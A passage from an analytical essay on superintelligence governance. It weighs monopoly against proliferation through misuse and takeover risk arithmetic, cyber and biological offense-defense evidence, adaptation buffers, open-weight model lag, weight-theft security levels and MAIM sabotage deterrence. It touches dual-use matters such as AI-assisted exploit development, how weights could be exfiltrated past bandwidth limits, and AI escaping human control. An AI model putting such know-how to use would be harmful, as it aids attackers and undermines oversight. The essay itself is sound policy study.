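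Holders can also collude or obey the same government. Suppose ten companies could each cause a catastrophe, but a president could order all ten to help with a coup. The misuse risk would be 9.6%, the same as for ten holders, while the takeover risk would be 10%, the same as for one. The total risk of 19.6% would be much higher than under a monopoly.

Gaps in capability matter even more than the number of holders. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers who spend ever more on training with developers whose budgets stay fixed. Those with fixed budgets still improve because chips and algorithms get better. They eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of games won against a human chess champion. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion. But the leaders may stay ahead forever on measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

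Some capabilities become dangerous at a fixed threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. But people's ability to resist a ruler depends on how their AI compares with the ruler's. A cheap model could therefore become good enough to cause a catastrophe while remaining far too weak to restrain the ruler, so its owner would add to the risk of misuse while barely reducing the risk of a takeover.

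Economists account for such gaps by calculating an "effective number" of equal rivals. They square each party's share of the total, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. If one holder has 90% of all AI capability and nine others split the rest equally, the effective number is only 1.2. Using this number, the takeover risk is 8.1%. The misuse risk for ten holders is still 9.6%, so the total is 17.7%, compared with 7.0% for two equal holders. A government that wants rivals to check one another should therefore worry more about how far they are behind the leader than about how many there are.

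Even with equal holders, t/n is a guess. If each added rival cut the takeover risk in half, the best number would be four instead of three. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) makes a similar objection to formal theories of nuclear proliferation. To predict whether another nuclear power makes deliberate war more likely, a theory has to predict how much that power changes each country's probability of starting one, and Brito and Intriligator thought most theories in economics and political science couldn't do this. They also suspected that accidents were the greater danger. If that is true of AI, threats of retaliation will do little to reduce p.

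### One holder with many users

One apparent compromise is for a single holder to let everyone use the AI. This could give people most of the benefits of AI, which the sums above don't include.

But users get little power to resist a holder who can switch the service off. If a president with sole control of superintelligence postponed an election, suspending the accounts of a few thousand reporters and organizers might be enough to block resistance, without cutting off the whole country. Or the AI could give those users slightly worse advice, which they might never notice. If the holder can read their requests, it will also know their plans.

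Access could still help before matters got that far, because reporters might discover a plot while the courts and the army were still willing to act. With the original numbers, however, wide use would have to reduce the takeover risk from 10% to 5.3% for one holder to do as well as three. This assumes that the users cause no catastrophes themselves. If they added one percentage point to the misuse risk, the takeover risk would have to fall to 4.3%.

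A law guaranteeing everyone access would help only as long as the holder obeyed it. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* says that designing the institution in charge of such a project could be the "highest-stakes constitutional design question in history". It also suggests that having several projects could remove much of the worry.

Users would have real leverage only if the arrangement included something the holder couldn't take back. A supreme court could keep its own copy of the AI and the computers to run it, but then there would be two holders and a second place to steal the weights from. If the key to the weights were divided among several institutions, as in the proposed international project, the government would no longer be a holder. Citizens could also keep older, safer models on their own computers. Nobody could switch these off remotely, and they would be useful for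 writing leaflets or checking official statistics, but they would be much weaker than a government's superintelligence.

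## Whether defenses can keep up when powerful AI spreads

In the worked example, adding holders of superintelligence reduced the total risk if each new holder also made everyone else harder to attack. Whether defenses would improve that quickly depends on the weapon. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where defenders are doing fairly well, and from biology, where their tools are much slower.

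### What each side has to show

The case for broad access holds only if, before attackers can use the shared AI, there is a workable defense against every cheap and catastrophic weapon it could design. One such weapon with no workable defense is enough for the security case. A workable defense can let some attacks through, as long as it keeps the damage well short of a catastrophe at a price people will pay.

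Strong defenses in one field therefore can't refute the security case. Even if all the world's software were secure, terrorists could still use biological viruses. A lack of defenses against those viruses doesn't settle the matter either, because developers could share a model that is excellent at programming but useless at virology. Separating skills this way gets harder with superintelligence, which by definition is good at nearly everything.

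Timing matters as much as the final balance between attack and defense. Suppose engineers need six weeks to repair a software flaw everywhere, and criminals need two weeks to turn it into an attack. If the engineers learn of the flaw five weeks before the criminals do, they will finish the repair a week before the attack is ready. If both learn of it on the same day, the criminals will have four weeks to use the attack before the repair is finished.

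### The cost argument

The five-premise security case predicts that attackers will have a large cost advantage, because they can concentrate on whatever the defender has neglected. On this view, as weapons and attackers multiply, spending on defense has to grow exponentially while spending on attack grows only linearly. The case compares this to missile defense, which an enemy can defeat by building more missiles or by hiding a bomb in a shipping container.

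The claim that defense costs grow exponentially with the number of weapons seems wrong. If the world needs a separate defense against each of 20 weapons, and each defense costs $50 billion, the total is $1 trillion. A twenty-first weapon adds another $50 billion, which is linear growth. Costs would grow exponentially only if every combination of weapons needed its own defense, since 20 weapons can be combined in over a million ways. Most combinations don't need one. For example, an air filter removes two viruses about as well as one, although two simultaneous pandemics would fill hospitals faster.

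Defense costs more than attack, but this also matters less than one might think. If an attack costs $1 million, the $1 trillion program costs a million times as much, yet that is still less than 1% of the world's annual output. Rich societies can outspend terrorists by a huge margin, but they can't buy a defense that nobody knows how to build.

Having many attackers is a more serious problem. If a defense stops 99% of attacks and 100 groups try, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring that below 10%, the defense would have to stop about 99.9%. Society can absorb the losses from burglary or credit card fraud, so defenses against them don't need to be that reliable, but even 99.9% seems too low for a weapon that could kill a billion people.

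On the other hand, a complicated attack gives defenders several chances to stop it. A bioterrorist might have to get past a model's safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. If each barrier independently stops 90% of attackers, only one in 10,000 gets through all four, and the chance that any of 100 attackers succeeds is about 1%. But a group with an unrestricted superintelligence might be good at every step. If each barrier independently stopped only half of such groups, one in 16 would succeed, and with 100 groups a catastrophe would be nearly certain. The cost argument is therefore most convincing for weapons that require few steps, or where AI can help with every step.

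### How the balance changes as both sides get stronger

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, the attacker gains at first and the defender later.

Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each finds a random set. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can expect x × (1 − x/100) zero-days.

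| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When tools for finding flaws are weak, attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give the attacker more to use. Once the tools can find over half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who has fewer and fewer flaws left to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in France's Maginot Line, which the Germans went around in 1940 because it did not cover the Belgian border. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to extend the line, which would have made the invasion harder.

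The same formula shows why defenders want access first. If they have found 90 flaws before the attacker starts, an attacker who finds 50 can expect only five zero-days instead of 25. Defenders may also benefit if both sides use similar AI, because they will then tend to find the same flaws. But the model favors defenders by assuming that developers add no new flaws and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it.

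Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defense eventually wins if defenders can cover every point an attacker could use and win at each point they cover. They doubt that this is possible in missile defense, because interceptors can miss, and too many in the air get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and ten interceptors meet ten missiles, two missiles get through on average. If 1,000 interceptors meet 1,000 missiles, 200 get through. Missile defense therefore holds up well as an example for the cost argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones might eventually be able to fill the air around a target, but they are unsure.

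They leave attacks with pathogens for future work. No country could prepare a vaccine for every possible virus, so defending against each weapon separately looks hopeless. But there are far fewer routes by which viruses spread from person to person. Cleaning the air in every school, office and train would come closer to covering all the places where an airborne virus could spread.

The rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense. For example, defending a city against nuclear weapons is extremely difficult, so the absence of nuclear war probably owes more to deterrence than to defense, and deterrence may fail when many actors hold a weapon.

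### Project Glasswing as a trial of defenders going first

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software and open-source code before criminals had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the project would add about 150 more organizations.

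The restriction reflected a real danger. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview could solve 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The institute's own report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also describes significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so real companies might be harder to break into.

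Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to do damage. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure exploitation, so the model was clearly a big advance in exploiting flaws.

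The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws that became public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a lot of new money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code other AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but the maintainers confirmed only one as a vulnerability, and its severity was low.

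Mosk measured the program's effects by comparing participating companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

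That last result is less encouraging than it sounds, because Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a company used to disclose 1,000 flaws, of which attackers soon exploited 14, or 1.4%. If it now discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6% without anyone being safer yet. The study is good evidence that publishing so many additional flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that the program prevented attacks. Still, some of the repaired flaws would presumably have been useful to attackers later. The comparison also assumes that Chinese disclosures are a fair guide to what American companies would have done without Mythos, and Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch.

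Glasswing protected some people better than others. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to companies, did not get the model. Those who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved on to other companies' code. This shift probably helped the other companies a little, but a hospital that depended on software from an excluded company still got much less protection than one that used Microsoft's.

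Supporters of a monopoly can argue that restricting the model made the head start possible. But under Glasswing, a private company gave many selected organizations access at once. A government with sole control could run a similar program, but it would have a reason not to report every flaw, since many governments keep zero-days for spying and sabotage. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four in Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note. Others can also find and exploit the flaws that a government keeps for its own attacks.

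### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models software repair as a queue. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and engineers can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week and passes 2,000 within a year. At that point, finding more flaws helps only by letting engineers choose the worst ones first.

Open-source software already has this problem, because volunteers maintain much of it. In May, Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November 2, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

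The figure is low partly because of delays that have little to do with maintainers. Many reports are recent, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws, though they confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers also leave some real flaws alone because attackers are unlikely to reach them. Companies with paid staff move faster. In three weeks, business customers using a public Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Their speed may explain why Mosk found no slowdown among large companies.

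Critics are less impressed. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Patrick Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own records. If Claude exaggerates, busy engineers will waste time on minor flaws.

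A patch protects only those who install it. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025, before Mythos, and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The organizations had fully patched only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In nearly a quarter of cases, attacks had begun by the day of publication, so even immediate patching would have been too late. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed roughly level with earlier years, at about 200, even though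 researchers were publishing far more flaws. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited 14.

These are early numbers, and they mostly cover a period when few criminals had a model as good as Mythos. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models what might happen next. In its model, the number of open flaws stays the same if AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, but rises sharply if only attackers speed up. Defenders therefore need AI to write, test and install patches as well as find flaws.

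Defenders might also be able to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws, with a computer checking the proof. Such proofs have usually taken years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years. AI that is good at writing proofs could greatly reduce that work. A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks at once, even by attackers with stronger AI, which is much better than removing flaws one at a time.

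Some of these proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, and no proof would stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Even so, software may be moving toward the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where better tools help defenders, provided people install the improved versions.

### Biology: written tests and laboratory work

To study whether AI helps novices with biology, researchers give some novices an AI model and others only the internet. The results depend greatly on whether the participants work on paper or in a laboratory.

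In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. They reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

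The likely explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when they look wrong. But because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a considerable effect. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It is decent evidence that the AI of that time did not enable ordinary people to do a virologist's work. It provides little evidence about superintelligence, or about what trained biologists could do with it.

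After a successful biological attack, defenses would spread much more slowly than software patches do. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Better AI could shorten the design stage by only a few days. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, and vaccinating people took many more months.

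Some defenses could be ready before anyone knows what the virus is. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If better ventilation prevents 40% of these infections, and masks prevent half of the rest, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough by itself. Even together, they would not stop a virus that normally spreads to six people, since each case would still lead to 1.8 more. Defenders would need a third measure or much better masks, and an attacker with a good enough AI might aim for a virus that defeats these defenses.

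### Why people cite mirror life

Supporters of the security case often mention mirror life because most biological defenses might fail against it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could evade many immune defenses in people, animals and plants, which evolved to recognize molecules of the ordinary shape. The viruses and many of the predators that control ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack them. Mirror bacteria might then spread through soil and water, and protecting every person would not protect crops or forests.

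This comes close to the weapon the security case depends on, one that is catastrophic and has no workable defense after release. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists expected that making one would take at least a decade and a large investment. They recommended that researchers not try and that funders not pay for it.

Mirror life is therefore hard to defend against but currently fairly easy to prevent. Only a few laboratories have the necessary skills, and outsiders could notice many of the intermediate steps. Superintelligence might change this by making the work fast enough for a small group to do in secret. It is unclear whether such a group would still need a well-equipped laboratory. If it would, governments could control laboratories instead of the AI.

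### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should not try to indefinitely prevent a dangerous capability from spreading. She recommends preparing society for it during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide spread.

Her reason is that a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, which is also a premise of the security case. Training the best model may always be expensive, but terrorists don't need the best model if last year's can help them attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's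 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls were enormously costly, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce material.

How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast costs fall and how the capability spreads. Suppose reproducing the capability costs $1 billion at first, and the groups people worry about can afford $1 million. If the cost falls by two thirds every year, the buffer lasts a little over six years. If the cost falls by 90% a year, the buffer lasts three years. If someone steals the weights or a developer publishes them, the buffer could end within days.

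Toner says she is not an expert on either field, but she sketches the kind of work that people would have to do in that time:

| Task | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Make attacks harder | Build the newest AI into widely used security tools | Screen orders for DNA and other key materials |
| Prepare likely targets | Help power, water and other essential services improve their security | Stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses |
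| Limit the damage | Plan how the economy would recover from a major attack | Detect outbreaks early and prepare to make vaccines quickly |

Much defensive work doesn't require the newest AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation is needed alongside restrictions on what models can do.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of dangerous capabilities by months or years, and researchers can get better at predicting those capabilities so that preparation starts earlier. Trials like Active Site's help with prediction. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because models were close enough to having it.

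Glasswing was in effect a short adaptation buffer. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and a government order interrupted access later that month. Nine weeks was enough time for the largest software companies to find and fix many flaws, but not for volunteer maintainers. Organizations in Verizon's study typically took 43 days to fully patch a single flaw, only 20 days less than the nine weeks.

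Buffers in biology would have to be much longer, because installing air filters in most of the world's public buildings could take a decade, and new drugs often take as long to develop. Toner admits that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very quickly and brings several crises at once. Her proposal is meant to counter people who misuse AI, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI that escapes human control.

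She still prefers it to indefinite restriction, which she expects to be oppressive and ineffective. But her plan depends on defenders finishing in time. If the buffer for some weapon is about to end and no defense is ready, a government has to either let the capability spread or extend the restrictions, and each extension requires it to watch more people than the last.

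## Whether a government could keep its monopoly

Restricting superintelligence helps only as long as the restrictions hold. A state monopoly could end if someone else built an equally strong model or stole the government's weights. A rival state might also sabotage the project before it was finished. Supporters of the security case need an answer to each of these threats, since they argue that nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

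### How far behind open models are

Today's AI companies are a rough guide to how quickly others could catch up with a monopolist. The usual measure is the lag between the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the strongest open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to match its score and counted the days between the two releases.

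The best open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, which was 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model at the same level. By December 3, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind open models usually are. Even on release day, several earlier open flagship models were two to six months behind.

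Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The method favors open models, because Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

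Both measures probably understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Developers of closed models also have models they haven't released. A government project would presumably keep its best model secret too, so outsiders would underestimate its lead.

Open models are further behind at hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure in October using Epoch's tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5 dates from June, and anyone could download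 a model with comparable hacking skills about five months later.

A model that is six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the open model Barry tested, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with an older closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and estimated that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude $12.50.

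These lags come from an open market, where competitors can learn from the leader's products, and a monopoly might lengthen them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips and of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. If the distillation accusation is true, some of Fable's ability reached a competitor without anyone stealing its weights. A government that sold no access would close this route, but it would also give up the benefits of wide use.

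An American monopoly would have an advantage in chips as well. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Stricter export controls could widen the gap. But China already has several laboratories within months of the leaders, and Washington can't order them to close. It could forbid American companies to publish weights, which would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, the best American open model, on December 1. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind at release and that Kimi was already well ahead of it. A ban covering only American companies would therefore have left the best open model available.

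### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the attempt to remove hacking skills

If developers could remove the dangerous skills from a model before publishing it, independent development would threaten a monopoly less. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

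Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted. For each flaw, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

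The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would barely hinder a criminal, who could expect about eight working attacks from ten such flaws instead of nine. The model was still far more dangerous than K3, apparently because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot's principle for deciding what to publish is that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. The principle ensures that defenders can use stronger models first. But it sets no upper limit on what Moonshot may publish, because each advance by a closed company allows an equally large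 advance in open models a few months later.

A monopoly would remove the public closed models that Moonshot compares itself with. Moonshot might then publish less or drop the principle. The government with the monopoly would have little influence over this unless it could persuade Beijing, the only government that can order Moonshot to stop.

### Cheaper training makes more developers to watch

A government that wants to prevent independent development has to find the training runs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from models dated 2012 to 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion in computing to train today would cost about $55 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper.

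The estimate is quite uncertain. If the halving takes fourteen months, the slow end of the range, the same model would still cost about $500 million after five years. If it takes five months, the fast end, the cost falls to about $2.4 million. A government might be able to watch everyone who can spend $500 million on computing, but many companies and some criminal gangs can afford $2.4 million.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If training methods also become about 2.8 times more efficient each year, the number of equally capable models that a year's new chips could train grows about sevenfold annually. If the chips installed this year could train ten models able to design a devastating weapon, those installed three years from now could train about 3,500. Inspectors trying to find a project training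 one such model would be looking for a tenth of the new chips this year, but less than 0.03% of them three years from now.

The location of the chips would help the United States at first, since it could license the large data centers on its own soil. It could also classify research on training methods, which would slow the fall in costs for everyone else. But researchers in other countries would keep finding and publishing better methods, and classification would not conceal the methods already known.

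Inspectors would also have to worry about people running finished models, which takes far less computing than training them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This trend may not hold for superintelligence, but if it does, controlling a dangerous capability would eventually mean controlling what people run on their home computers.

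### Stealing the weights

A rival that can't train a model may be able to steal one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack an AI developer, including bribing employees and tampering with its hardware suppliers. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

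| Security level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
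| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended some measures that companies could adopt soon, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer employees access to the weights. It concluded that stopping the most capable states from stealing the weights would take much more investment and probably years of work. Developers would need hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

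A monopoly on superintelligence would need at least SL5, and even that may be too low. A government that expected a rival's AI to defeat its nuclear weapons would surely spend more than $1 billion to get a copy.

Companies have improved their security since RAND's report, but the stricter protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were initially meant to stop only most criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. They were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. A government project would have better counterintelligence and could require security clearances, though Davidson and Hadshar were unsure how much merging the companies would help against China.

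Governments also lose secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working on the Manhattan Project. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool from the National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The agency had kept the tool secret for years, but it could not control its use after the leak.

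The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, parameters being the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes. If the building's outgoing connections carried at most one megabyte per second, a thief using all of that capacity would need about five weeks to send the file, and guards might well notice in that time. RAND recommended such limits, but they wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a portable drive.

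Such a strict limit is hard to combine with wide access. A service that sends text to a million people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, needs 200 megabytes per second. A thief who could disguise the weights as 1% of this traffic would have all of them in about two and a half weeks. A monopolist who wants to give everyone access must therefore either weaken one of the best defenses against theft or run the public service on smaller models whose loss would matter less.

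### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival state that could neither match nor steal a superintelligence might try to stop others from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The paper calls this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI at the time of publication.

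If the United States started a crash program to build superintelligence before anyone else, China would have reason to sabotage it, whether China expected the Americans to succeed and disarm it or to lose control of their AI. China might begin by spying, then hack the training runs to corrupt them, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The United States could do the same to a Chinese program. If both governments expect sabotage, neither has much to gain from seeking a monopoly.

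Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, without any treaty. They argue that an American "Manhattan Project" like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would be hard to hide and would invite sabotage or lead China to race faster. To make the standoff safer, they suggest that governments agree on which provocations justify which responses, build data centers far from cities, and use AI to help inspect one another's projects.

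Critics doubt that governments would notice a bid for monopoly in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, since a better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer of them. DeepSeek surprised many American observers this way in early 2025. The last steps to superintelligence could also happen within weeks if AI takes over AI research. Without clear evidence, a government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a real bid for monopoly.

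*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) also argues that sabotage probably wouldn't work well enough to deter a rival. It contrasts sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which is so destructive and so likely to succeed that no sane leader would risk it. Hacking a training run may only delay it, and a developer that loses a building can resume if it has copies of the weights elsewhere. If China had a 60% chance of noticing an American bid in time and a 50% chance of then stopping it, the bid would still succeed 70% of the time. A president who expected world dominance as the prize might accept those odds.

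The last objection concerns escalation. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, points out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on attacking first. This gives each side a reason to strike before the other has protected its data centers. Bombing a data center on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival may not believe the threat.

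Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence doesn't require a perfectly clear red line or complete information, and that governments can clarify their limits by talking to each other. They add that the threat can start with hacking and other measures well short of bombing. In their view, states will be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to plan for sabotage than to ignore it.

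The reply is right about uncertainty. A government can be deterred without being certain it would fail, because even a 30% chance of losing a trillion-dollar project, along with some chance of war, is a serious risk. Repeated attempts would increase that risk. If China could make five attempts, each with an independent 30% chance of causing a serious setback, the chance of at least one setback would be 83%. The reply is weaker if the final advance takes only weeks, since China might not have time for five attempts, and a setback might not last long enough to matter.

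The critics' arguments do little to support the case for a monopoly. To keep its monopoly, a government with sole control of superintelligence would have to find and shut down other countries' hidden projects, the task the critics say is too hard. Superior AI might make this easier. But until a government seeking a monopoly had superior AI, it would be no better than its rivals at finding hidden projects, and it would be giving them a strong reason to attack.

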